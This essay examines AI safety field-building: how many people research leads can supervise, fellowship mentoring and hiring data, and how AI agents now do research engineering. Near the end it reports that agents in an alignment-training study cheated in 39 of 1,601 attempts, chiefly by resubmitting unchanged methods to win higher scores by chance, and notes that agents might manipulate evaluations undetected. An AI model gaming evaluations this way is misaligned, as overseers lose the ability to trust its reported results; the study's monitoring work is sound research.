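Take an invented lead who works 45 hours a week. Administration takes 10 hours and the lead's own experiments take 15, which leaves 20 for supervision. If each person on the team needs four hours, the lead can supervise five people. In general,

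team size = (45 − 10 − hours of own experiments) ÷ hours of supervision per person,

rounded down. If the lead gives up the experiments, the 35 hours left are enough for eight people. The lead could instead keep the experiments and bring in a research manager who takes over half of each person's supervision. Each person then needs only two of the lead's hours, so the team can grow to 10.

| How the lead works | Hours for supervision | Lead's hours per person | Team size |
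|---|---|---|---|
| Runs experiments | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Gives up experiments | 35 | 4 | 8 |
| Runs experiments, has a manager | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Gives up experiments, has a manager | 35 | 2 | 17 |

The manager spends 20 hours a week on the team of 10, so one full-time manager could support two such leads. Those 20 hours add five people to the team, while the lead giving up 15 hours of experiments adds only three. But this holds only if a manager can do half of a lead's supervision and the manager and lead need no time to keep each other informed.

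Suppose the organisation gives eight engineers to a lead who has only 20 hours for them. If the lead spends four hours on each of five engineers, the other three wait for direction and add nothing. If the lead divides the time equally, each engineer gets two and a half hours, and the lead may stop reading samples of the data. The team may then publish a result that a closer look would have overturned.

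How much supervision people need also depends on the work. An engineer repairing a shared tool, who can test the repair, might need an hour a week, so 20 hours would be enough for 20 such engineers. Someone trying to explain a surprising result might need a whole day. A few leads could manage Cotra's projects only if most of the work were closer to the engineer's.

### How many people managers and mentors take on

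In the comments on MATS's 2024 interview report, one co-author roughly estimated wanting one or two Amplifiers as managers and five to 10 Iterators for each new safety team at an existing organisation. That suggests about five Iterators per manager, although the ranges allow anything from 2.5 to 10. If the organisation couldn't have hired the team without a manager, the co-author credited the manager with about half the team's output, equivalent to 2.5 to 5 employees.

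Fellowship mentors usually take on fewer people. MATS's *Summer 2022* programme had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, or more than four fellows each. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) counts 63 fellows and lists the number of mentors as 20 in one place and 23 in another, so each mentor had about three fellows. MATS's *Summer 2026* programme has 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor.

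This fall doesn't show that mentors can handle fewer people than before. Many projects in 2026 have several mentors. In one large group, researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere propose projects and become the main mentors for their own. Others can join as co-mentors, and some of them come to meetings only when needed. Many mentors also have jobs at these organisations and may supervise colleagues there, so the ratio shows only how many extra people they took on, which may be well below their limit.

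A few mentors take on many more. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, had 10 fellows in winter 2023–24. He had first trained 30 people remotely for a month, ending with a research sprint in pairs, and picked the 10 mainly on how they did in the sprint. Selecting people this way probably reduces the supervision each one needs later, but it takes up the mentor's time beforehand.

Rocket and colleagues found that mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with each fellow, and a mean of three. At two hours per person, the hypothetical lead could supervise 10 people without a manager. In 2026, MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, but the amount varies. One theory mentor offers each fellow an hour alone and a two-hour group meeting. At the Alignment Research Center, two or three hours a week is not uncommon. *What I like about MATS and research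 management*, an essay by a MATS research manager, gives the default as 30 minutes.

Leads can also save time by meeting several people at once. At LASR Labs, a London programme, teams of three or four write a paper together under one supervisor. A one-hour meeting with four people takes 15 minutes of the supervisor's time per person. But people may be less open in a group. One MATS mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones after a research manager passed on feedback from the fellows.

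Another way to get more supervision is to accept less experienced mentors. SPAR, a programme run by the field-building organisation Kairos, welcomes graduate students and former fellows as mentors and doesn't require mentoring experience. It expects most mentors to spend 2 to 15 hours a week, depending on how many people they take on.

Mentors' time isn't always what limits these programmes. Rocket and colleagues called it MATS's limiting constraint, but also reported that MATS couldn't afford as many fellows as its mentors wanted, and that most mentors got fewer than they had asked for. In a later interview with Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, Kidd still described mentorship as the main bottleneck in AI safety, but said that at least 100 would-be mentors, and maybe 150, met MATS's standard without getting a place. MATS passes their names on to other programmes, so some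 of them may be mentoring elsewhere.

### The research manager's job

In 2023, MATS noted that mentors often had only one or two hours a week to discuss the technical side of fellows' research. Fellows could see MATS support staff about planning, productivity and careers, but these staff rarely spoke to the mentors. Two fellows with the same mentor might also see different support staff, which made shared problems harder to notice.

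That autumn, MATS tried a different arrangement with Ethan Perez. A research manager met each of his fellows every week and asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, and whether they needed more computing power or had feedback for Perez. The manager then sent Perez a weekly summary. Perez said the summaries provided almost all the value of his individual check-ins, and MATS adopted the arrangement more widely.

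Managers now do much more than write these summaries. According to *What I like about MATS and research management*, the mentor discusses the research and the manager helps with everything else, including missed goals, quarrels between teammates, job applications and sleep. Each MATS manager has about six fellows, and a senior manager leads three or four managers. Pivotal Research, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London for about 25 people, also gives each fellow a weekly meeting with a mentor and weekly help from a research manager.

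In the invented example, a manager saves a lead with five people 10 hours a week. Rocket and colleagues found that the median MATS mentor reported gaining only four productive hours over the whole 10-week programme, and the mean was 8.9. The example would predict 60 hours for a mentor with three fellows. Judging by the totals, only about 15 mentors answered, and they had to guess how much they would have done without a manager. Even so, the gap is large enough that expecting a manager to halve a lead's supervision time looks optimistic.

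The main reason may be that managers gave fellows help they wouldn't otherwise have had. When MATS asked mentors whether they would have spent the extra time with fellows themselves, 57% said probably not. The fellows seem to have gained more than the mentors, with a median gain of 10 productive hours and a mean of 21. A good manager can therefore help a team get more done even if the lead still can't supervise more people.

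Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, roughly estimated the benefit of research management in a MATS recruitment post. Fellows thought it helped them get 18% more done on average, so a manager with six fellows would add slightly more than the work of one extra fellow. Filan thought it plausible, but not obvious, that the figures could be taken at face value.

This is much less than the co-author's estimate of 2.5 to 5 employees, but the two estimates measure different things. Filan considered fellows who already had mentors, while the co-author considered a manager without whom the organisation couldn't have hired the team at all. The larger figure therefore only makes sense if a shortage of managers is preventing the hiring.

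### Managers without research experience

Some of a lead's supervision takes little scientific knowledge. A manager who has never run an experiment can find out why an engineer still has no access to a computer, or notice that two teammates have stopped talking, but will find it much harder to notice that an experiment can't answer the question it was designed for.

Suppose one of the lead's four hours with each person goes to coordination and the other three go to plans and results. A manager with no research experience could take over only the coordination hour, which would allow a team of six. A manager who knew enough to discuss plans might take over two hours, which would allow the team of 10.

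Mentors seem to value this knowledge. In the winter 2023–24 survey by Rocket and colleagues, 40% of mentors with a research manager suggested that the manager could have more research experience. But all except one were satisfied with how much time their manager gave them, and every mentor who answered wanted to keep working with a research manager. MATS likewise warns in its recruitment post that being friendly and supportive isn't enough for a manager with no technical background.

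Kidd told Haimes that Amplifiers are like technical programme managers in the software industry, who may write little code but need to understand what goes into it. He said most of MATS's research managers had academic experience, though some came from product management or consulting. He also knew of excellent Amplifiers who had no doctorate or technical master's degree but understood enough of the subject or had a technical co-founder.

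Experience from another industry can qualify someone to be a research manager. *About my Job*, by a MATS research manager, describes ten years as a technical product manager in finance after a degree in aerospace engineering. Research managers also don't need to enjoy doing research. *What I like about MATS and research management* is by a manager who enjoys coaching people and learning about many subjects, but dislikes doing research.

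Hiring such people takes little research away from the field, because they probably wouldn't have become leads. Promoting an excellent researcher into management takes away more. Google DeepMind has separate people managers and research leads, according to the 2024 report's co-author, so a good scientist there may be able to direct research without taking on every management duty. Kidd told Haimes that the field still had no good way of training Amplifiers.

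### Group size in other sciences

Biologists have been deciding how many people to put under one lead for much longer than AI safety researchers have. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015) collected data on 398 leads in the life sciences at British universities for *Research groups*. The average group had 7.3 people including the lead, and the largest had 31. Groups twice as large published about 48% more papers, and their papers were cited at nearly the same rate.

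The obvious explanation is that leads of large groups have too little time for each person, but Cook and colleagues found little sign of this. A straight line fitted the data about as well as a curve:

papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × number of people other than the lead.

Each additional person was associated with about the same number of extra papers, regardless of group size. Output per person fell as groups grew because the lead contributed about as much as five other people, and that contribution was a smaller share of a larger group's total. Two leads with five people between them would produce about 30 papers, roughly as many as one lead with 10 people, who would produce about 29.

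Cook and colleagues concluded that universities would get more papers by funding more leads, each with a small group, unless other staff cost less than a fifth as much as a lead. An experienced AI engineer surely costs more than that. But their advice assumes that universities can find more good leads, and Kidd thinks alignment organisations can't easily do that. Cook and colleagues also warned that recruiting more leads would probably lower their average quality.

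The straight line might also make large groups look better than they are. A very capable lead may attract more people and keep all of them productive, while an average lead would struggle with the same number. *Revisiting size effects in higher education research productivity* (2018) examined 183 academic fields and found that in 59 of them, differences in researcher quality could explain any link between group size and productivity. A study that only compares large groups with small ones can't show what would happen if an average lead took on five more people.

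*Bibliometric Index for Academic Leadership* (2016) estimates that an average lead can handle a group of at most 17 if the lead made the most important conceptual contribution to each paper, and at most 11 if the lead and the first author contributed equally. Both figures come from a model of how much credit each author deserves, so they are weak evidence about how many people a lead can teach or check.

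Members of larger research groups also have to find time for one another. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a group of six has 15 and a group of 11 has 55. *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) argued that quality rises with size while people can still collaborate with most of their colleagues. Beyond some size, the group splits into smaller ones and adding people helps less.

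In the results of a British research assessment from 2008, the quality of applied mathematics research rose with group size up to about 12 or 13 people and then levelled off. In physics, the turning point was about twice as high. *Academic research groups* (2015) adds that extra staff in groups above the turning point increase the amount of research but not its quality.

But Kenna and Berche counted everyone a university submitted in a subject as one group, so a group could contain many leads. The largest in applied mathematics had 80 people. The turning point therefore shows roughly how many colleagues a researcher can work with, and a lead who has to check everyone's results may reach a limit with far fewer people. It still suggests that a small alignment organisation could gain from having several leads who discuss each other's work.

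### What a lead loses by leaving experiments

Mentoring already takes time from leads' own research. When Rocket and colleagues asked mentors what they would give up to take on one more fellow, 95% said progress on their own projects and only 20% said time with their other fellows. Most leads could therefore have supervised more people if they had been willing to do less research themselves.

Whether this would be worthwhile depends on how much the lead's own work contributes. On Cook and colleagues' line, going from five people to eight adds 5.7 papers over five years. The lead's own contribution is 10.1 papers, so total output would rise unless giving up experiments cut that contribution by more than about 56%. The line doesn't show how much of the contribution comes from running experiments rather than having ideas, raising money or correcting other people's work. Cook and colleagues also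 noted that a lead might contribute less as a group grows.

A lead who stops running experiments may also become a worse supervisor. Someone who works with the models every week knows how long an experiment should take and which results look suspicious. A lead who sees only charts depends on the team to mention anything odd. In the invented study of dangerous requests, the labelling model sometimes mistook polite partial answers for refusals, and someone had to read the replies to notice the mistake.

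There is little direct evidence on how quickly this kind of judgement fades. Employers interviewed by MATS in 2025 said that experienced engineers recognised badly designed code from AI systems, while junior engineers often accepted it. This suggests that practical experience makes people better at judging work they didn't do themselves, but it doesn't show whether a lead with ten years' experience would lose that ability after a year spent in meetings.

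A lead can still run some experiments. In the invented example, a lead with seven people has seven hours a week for them, enough to repeat part of someone's analysis or try out a new model. Adding an eighth person cuts this to three hours.

### How fast leads can train new leads

Supervision can also produce the next leads. If each lead trains *n* people every three years and a share *p* of them become leads, then

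leads after three years = leads now × (1 + *n* × *p*).

Suppose each lead trains five people every three years and one in five becomes a lead. The number of leads then doubles every three years, or grows about 26% a year. If only one in ten becomes a lead, the number rises by half every three years, or about 14% a year. Starting from 10 leads, the field would have 80 after nine years in the first case and about 34 in the second. These figures don't account for departures, so real growth would be slower.

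McAleese's estimate of 21% annual growth in technical staff lies between these two rates. If the number of leads grew 14% a year while staff grew 21%, the average lead would have about 6% more people to supervise each year.

The share of trainees who become leads is hard to predict. The closest figure comes from Rocket and colleagues, who report that mentors thought 16% of the 56 fellows they assessed could found a new AI safety research organisation. If 16% of the people each lead trained became leads, the number of leads would grow by about 22% a year. But the mentors were judging potential after a few months, and someone who could found an organisation might choose to work for an existing one.

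Larger teams produce more new leads only if people still learn enough. If one in five trainees becomes a lead, a team of five produces one new lead. A lead who gives up experiments to train eight people also produces one if the share falls to one in eight, as does a lead with a manager and 10 people if it falls to one in ten. Someone who works beside a lead every day might learn to choose good experiments, while someone with half the contact might only learn to carry them out.

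Fellows' comments to MATS suggest that contact with mentors matters. One fellow worked mostly alone, met their mentor for only 20 to 30 minutes a week in the last weeks, and got only a small part of the programme's value from mentorship. Another fellow, whose mentor read updates daily and sent new ideas several times a week, considered mentorship the most valuable part of the programme. These are only two cases, and the mentors may have differed in skill as well as in the time they gave.

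A program can also raise the share of its alumni who become research leads by choosing different people. Kidd told Haimes that MATS tries to admit those who can become research leads and field-builders fastest, rather than those it can improve the most. He also thought selection mattered more than training. So if many MATS alumni become leads, some of the credit belongs to whoever trained them before they applied.

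## Whether the field can employ the people it trains

Training increases alignment research only if someone then employs the newcomers or pays for their work. A typical newcomer takes an introductory course, learns practical skills at a bootcamp, does a fellowship and then looks for a job. Each step has records, though most come from the organisations that run the programmes.

### From a first course to a fellowship

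Many people start with BlueDot. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them, about one in seven, now work full-time in AI safety.

The ARENA bootcamp taught only 26 people in person in London in May and June 2026. On the last day of an earlier round, ARENA found that four participants had confirmed offers to start or continue full-time technical safety work, while 23 were applying or planning to apply. Five weeks is a short time to get an offer, but the count doesn't show whether those 23 later found such work.

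Some people then join a part-time research programme such as SPAR before trying for a full-time fellowship, but many skip steps. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examines the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes. Only 12.4% listed an earlier fellowship, although people may leave out less prestigious programmes.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of the programme's data that isn't on MATS's own website, gives these figures for summer 2026:

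| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made a mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Got an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The biggest cut came before any mentor saw the applications. A language model graded each one, and for experimental research MATS combined the grades as follows:

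score = 0.5 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills.

MATS also reduced the research grade by 40% if the applicant's experience was far from the mentors' subjects. Suppose each grade runs from 0 to 100. An excellent engineer with 90 for technical skills, 80 for soft skills and 50 for research in a distant field would score about 59 after the reduction. A weaker engineer with 60 for technical skills, the same soft skills and 80 for closely related research would score 73. General engineers can get in, but they need more than engineering skill.

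About 26% of these applicants had applied to MATS before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. People also apply to several programmes at once, so adding up applications greatly overstates how many people want to join the field.

Applying can take a lot of time. MATS told candidates for its autumn 2026 programme that an application takes one to two hours. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) describes an unsuccessful applicant for the previous winter's programme who spent 22 hours: four on the general form, 13 on the forms for individual mentors, and five on two tests.

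### More fellows than new posts

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, even though many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Many also leave places empty, which suggests that they turn applicants away for not meeting a standard, as well as for lack of space. But the review points out that even good selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, so programmes may reject some promising people.

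The expected number of fellows is 3.3 to 4.1 times McAleese's count of 604 technical FTEs. If that count grew by 21% in 2026, the field would gain about 127 posts, almost exactly the number of offers MATS made for one summer. On those figures, there would be 16 to 20 fellows for each new post.

That ratio is too high because the two figures cover different things. The fellows include people who will go into policy work, students who will return to their degrees, and some who do two fellowships. The count of posts leaves out many university researchers and probably too many company staff. Employers also hire to replace people who leave, which growth in the total doesn't show.

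A more generous calculation still leaves a gap. Suppose 500 of 2,000 fellows work on policy and 11% of the rest go on to another fellowship, the share Clay found. That leaves about 1,335 people for technical posts. If McAleese missed half the field and the field grows by 25% a year, there would be 300 new technical posts, or one for every four or five of these fellows. Many of the others would have to live on grants, replace people who leave, return to university or work outside the field.

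AI companies are adding to the number of fellows too. OpenAI began a pilot fellowship in September 2026 that runs until February 2027.

### What alumni do afterwards

The best-known figure on outcomes comes from MATS, which says that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. It also says that 10% co-founded still-active start-ups in the field.

People can work on AI safety without having a post. In December 2024, MATS followed up 18 of the 36 people who had continued their research for four months after the main programme. About five months after they finished, 61% were working on AI safety full-time, but 33% were doing independent research and 22% were studying for a doctorate. Only 6% worked at technical safety organisations, and 17% (three people) had no job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned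 this and succeeded.

The sample is tiny, and five months is a short time to find a job. But mentors had endorsed these people, and their research plans had passed a second review. Their difficulties suggest that even a well-regarded fellowship doesn't guarantee a job.

Clay also estimated that about 80% of fellows across the nine programmes were working in AI safety. He called the figure directional because he judged quickly from online profiles, without a formal definition of AI safety work. His data included people who were still in a fellowship, and may have missed people who left the field, since they may never mention the fellowship on LinkedIn.

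The clearest evidence of hiring comes from a fellowship run by an employer, Anthropic. The company says that more than 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined its staff to work full-time on AI safety. Its researchers had already worked with them for about four months. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the others wanted a job there, or how many found safety work elsewhere.

### What would show that the training made the difference

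MATS admits people who already have strong research records and want to work on AI safety, and many of them would have entered the field anyway. BlueDot has tried to estimate how much difference its own training made. Of 342 people who took its 2022 alignment course, 18 already worked in AI safety and 123 did later. BlueDot estimated that only 20 of the 123 would not have been working in the field without the course. It thought the course had helped others find better opportunities or become more effective, but these benefits are harder to count.

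A stronger test would compare fellows with similar people who didn't get a place. In summer 2026, MATS mentors ranked 189 people, of whom 126 got offers and 63 were waitlisted. MATS could fill the last places by lottery among candidates its mentors considered equally good, then follow both groups for several years. It would have to ask both groups the same questions and keep trying to reach those who stopped replying. Without a lottery, it could compare people just above and below the cut, though mentors may have had good reasons for their rankings.

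One cohort would be too small to give a precise estimate. If 80% of the 126 fellows and 65% of the 63 others later worked in AI safety, the difference would be 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 29 points. With three cohorts of that size, the interval would be about 7 to 23 points. MATS now plans three cohorts a year, so it could recruit enough people within a year.

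The comparison would also have to account for rejected candidates who enter another fellowship, because for them it would show only how much better MATS is than that fellowship.

A programme can also help its own fellows without enlarging the field. If there are 100 jobs and a fellowship helps someone get one, another candidate goes without. Of the 123 alumni who responded to a 2025 MATS survey, 32 said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their résumé, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. Better skills let a person do more research, while a better résumé may mostly change who gets the job. References can still help the field if they lead employers to hire people they would otherwise have overlooked or fill posts they would have left open. The respondents chose to take part and were probably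 more successful than average.

### Why employers rely on references

Suppose a research lead has 20 hours a week for supervision and spends four on each of five people. If one of them leaves, a replacement who needs two hours would leave the lead with two to spare, while one who needs eight would take four hours from the rest of the team. The second candidate may have more long-term promise, but hiring them would reduce the team's research now. An employer might reasonably leave the post empty until someone more independent applies.

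Interviewers learn little about how well a candidate works independently. A candidate may discuss an experiment intelligently for an hour but still spend two months on a project they should have dropped after one. Someone who has worked with the candidate has seen what they do when an experiment fails.

The people MATS interviewed in 2025 gave most weight to having worked with a candidate themselves, or to a strong recommendation from a researcher whose judgement they knew. They found ordinary academic references of little use because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

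A careful mentor's recommendation can be much better evidence than an interview that a candidate can work independently, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose one in five candidates can work independently. If 80% of them pass an interview and 40% of the others do too, a candidate who passes has a 33% chance of being independent. If a careful mentor strongly recommends 70% of the independent candidates and only 5% of the others, a recommended candidate has a 78% chance, even without an interview. If a professor recommends everyone, the chance stays at 20%.

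There is less evidence that references predict good research. MATS (2026), a wider analysis of five cohorts that is again unsigned and hosted outside MATS's own site, found that references from AI safety organisations were the type most strongly linked to selection. The link between these references and mentors' later ratings was modest and mostly disappeared after controlling for other facts about the applicant. The analysis also found that a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. However, mentors rated only the people they had admitted, and predictors of success are harder to find in a group that has already passed a strict selection.

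Reliance on references favours people who already know someone in the field. A newcomer may be turned down for a fellowship because they lack a trusted reference, which they may need a fellowship to get.

### Experienced people trying to get in

People in the field also say they want experienced hires, but many experienced people find it hard to enter. A recent round of 25 interviews covered 18 experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety and seven people who led organisations or helped them recruit. The professionals averaged about 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law, government and operations. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs.

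One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including eight hours of written tests, several interviews and a work trial. Nine candidates said they didn't know what employers were looking for, and three organisations admitted that they struggled to judge experience from outside the field. Seven of the professionals could no longer keep investing in the move into the field. Five had started their own projects.

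Employers described difficulty identifying good candidates. One received 670 applications for a single post. Recruiters met candidates whose résumés matched a job description perfectly but who couldn't talk about the experience listed. One organisation found that people with impressive operations careers did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate with a less obvious background did well.

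Most of the professionals had come forward after an earlier article about problems with hiring, so they were probably more frustrated than a typical applicant. The interviewers also didn't separate people who had found jobs from those still looking. The interviews give examples of how hiring can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

Some of the professionals thought employers worried too much about hiring the wrong person and too little about leaving posts empty. Whether to hire now or keep searching depends partly on how long the work will matter. Suppose an employer can hire now with a 70% chance of success, or search for six more months and raise the chance to 85%. A good hire does a month's useful work each month, and a bad one uses up three months of colleagues' work before leaving. If nobody replaces a bad hire, hiring now yields an average of 15.9 months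 of work over two years, against 14.9 for waiting. Over five years, waiting is better, at 45.5 months against 41.1. An employer who expects the next two years to be decisive should therefore accept more risk in hiring.

### Too few generalists

Generalist posts seem harder to fill than research posts. Generalists run programmes, manage operations, organise events and recruit staff. People who train newcomers report that a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a generalist post often attracts only 0 to 5 who meet the main requirements. They base this on their own hiring and on anecdotes, and some of them were about to launch a programme for generalists, so they had a reason to stress the problem.

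80,000 Hours reports that IAPS, an AI policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when it tried to hire someone to help run the program.

Training programmes focus mostly on research. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and 300 fellows in other kinds of work. Even a fellowship for people who organise university AI safety groups has mostly produced aspiring researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests two reasons: the organisers often study computer science, and technical jobs pay better.

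The standard for generalists also rules out many capable people. Organisations can usually hire accountants and lawyers from other fields, but they want programme managers who care about the mission and already know the people and debates in AI safety. The review claims that there are almost no pools of people with field-building experience outside the community. When a reader questioned this, its author replied that such people exist but are very hard to find. Another reader disagreed, pointing to the environmental, labour and health movements, which have employed organisers for decades. If that reader is right, recruiting organisers more effectively and teaching them about AI safety for a few months might achieve more than training beginners.

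A shortage of operations staff can also limit the number of research jobs. An organisation that can't find a head of operations may be unable to hire several researchers it could otherwise afford. In that case, training a suitable operations manager could open several research posts, while another newly trained researcher would add to the number of people looking for one.

### Proposed changes to hiring and training

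Some of the employers MATS interviewed proposed four-week work trials purely to assess candidates. They thought they could see four to five times as many people this way as in a longer fellowship, though the candidates would produce less research. But employers would learn even less about candidates' independence in four weeks than in the three-month fellowships that interviewees already found too short. At four hours a week each, five people on four-week trials would also take 80 hours of leads' time, compared with 48 for one fellow over 12 weeks. People with a job and a family may find it hard to take part.

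The interviewees also wanted every fellow to leave with a standard evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would take little effort and would help fellows whose mentors aren't well known. But the evaluations might be less informative than they seem. MATS found that a single overall impression accounted for 60 to 70% of the variation in the ratings it already collects, so mentors who liked a fellow tended to give high marks for everything. Mentors might also give higher marks once those marks affected fellows' chances of getting a job.

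Programmes could make better use of the people they turn down. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests telling candidates if they met the standard but were rejected for lack of space, and inviting them straight to the second round of another programme. The 63 people on MATS's waiting list would be obvious people to invite. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, offers model rejection letters that direct people to other ways into the field. These measures would save applicants' time and might fill some of the empty places, but they wouldn't create jobs.

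New programmes for generalists and founders aim more directly at the shortage. A three-month residency in summer 2026 had room for 15 to 30 generalists, who would run projects such as conferences or recruitment services for small organisations. Its organisers hoped to find jobs within a year for most of those who wanted one. MATS added a track for founders and people who build the field in autumn 2026. It's too early to know where the participants will work.

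### The funders' case for more training

People who fund training argue that it multiplies their effect, because a researcher contributes one career, while someone who helps ten others enter the field can take partial credit for ten. 80,000 Hours applies this argument to BlueDot, which has a team of seven. If its courses made each of the nearly 1,000 alumni now in the field 10% more likely to join, they produced the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. BlueDot's own estimate for 2022 is higher, crediting the course with 20 of 123 careers, or 16%.

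Coefficient Giving's field-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its best evidence of the work's effect is a 2023 survey of people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. According to 80,000 Hours, over 60% of respondents named a specific field-building project as one of the most important influences on their path. But Coefficient Giving conducted the survey itself and found some of the respondents through organisations it funded. The survey also left out people who took part in the same projects and then chose other careers.

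The argument for training more people is strongest when an extra person leads to extra research, which is doubtful if 20 qualified people already want the same post. The funders' best answer is that some trainees create posts. MATS has trained 446 fellows and says around 10% of its alumni, or about 45 people, have co-founded AI safety start-ups. If each start-up had two of these alumni as founders and a total staff of five to nine, the fellows would have created roughly 110 to 200 posts. That would be a large contribution from one programme, but fewer posts than the number of people it trained.

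Funders can also direct money towards the people employers can't find. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* concludes that more programmes would still be worthwhile if they brought in senior people or filled the remaining gaps. For example, a programme that turns experienced managers into research managers could help organisations employ some of the junior researchers already looking for work.

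## What changes when AI systems do the engineering

When Cotra and Jones called for more engineers in 2021, people wrote almost all the code in alignment research. Researchers now hand much of that work to AI agents, which are language models that can write and run software, read the results and keep working for hours. A team that once had to hire an engineer may be able to buy the same work by the hour. How much extra research the team gets depends on how well agents do the rest of the research and how much of a research lead's time they take up.

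### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents for every day they worked themselves. The median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day at public prices. Over 250 working days, that would come to more than $150,000, about what the Fund for Alignment Research would have paid a full-time engineer.

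The agents still needed human help. Over six months, staff intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI didn't report how long the interventions took, so a one-line correction may count the same as an hour of redesign. It also used an AI system to judge success and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. The figures therefore provide little evidence about work whose quality is hard to judge.

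Agents now provide some of the help that experienced engineers used to give. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but fewer people came in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote, though, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and to become the main limits on progress, possibly along with compute.

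These figures cover all of OpenAI's AI research, not just alignment, and count managers and infrastructure staff as researchers. OpenAI also sells agents, though that gives it no reason to exaggerate how often people had to intervene.

In the invented example, a research question takes three months of a lead's thinking and 12 months of engineering, which four engineers can share and finish in three months, so an answer takes six months. If agents make each engineer 10 times as fast, the engineering takes about nine days and an answer takes 3.3 months, so the team answers 1.8 times as many questions. Hiring four more engineers would then save less than five days per question, compared with six weeks without the agents.

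### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether agents could also come up with the ideas. Chen and Kirchner are at Anthropic, whose model Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents. The agents tried to train language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
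| Sycophancy | Abandons a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or tool result |
| Power seeking | Acts harmfully or secretly to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
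| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel on a small public model for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a training method, described it in a short paper and wrote the code. Another AI system checked that the code didn't use test data or copy answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents could see one another's results and build on them.

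The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

A method that raised a model's score from 40% to 70% would get 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean across three to five tests, which multiplies the shares together before taking a root, so a method that got 0.5 on two tests and zero on a third would score zero overall. An ordinary average would give it 0.33. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

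The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for the same tests. They averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On three of them, no human idea improved the safety score without harming the model's other abilities.

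Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never got to improve their ideas after seeing the results, whereas the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts. The best of 150 scores is also partly luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied at random with a standard deviation of three points, the top score would on average be about eight points too high, compared with about three points for four methods. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might also have had stronger ideas.

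The difference in cost is clearer. An agent used about $4 of model time an hour, so running five agents for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips. The researchers earned $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours. If attempts at a problem can be scored reliably, a lead can now buy about 150 of them for roughly what one researcher earns in a day.

The agents didn't seem to need a researcher to choose their direction, either. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. But all the agents read a survey of existing research first. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on an approach from 2023. When the agents worked without the survey, their score fell from 29% to 21%, though this was a single run. The agents were doing much of an Iterator's work, but the study doesn't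 show that they could start a new agenda.

People had also chosen the failures and checked the tests. When agents had only one test to improve on, their gains didn't carry over to other tests, so the results depended on someone choosing a good set of tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should build the tests, agents should search for methods, and people should then refine the best ones.

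A monitoring system caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from confirmed cheating, but they warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might manipulate the evaluation.

### Two questions without a score

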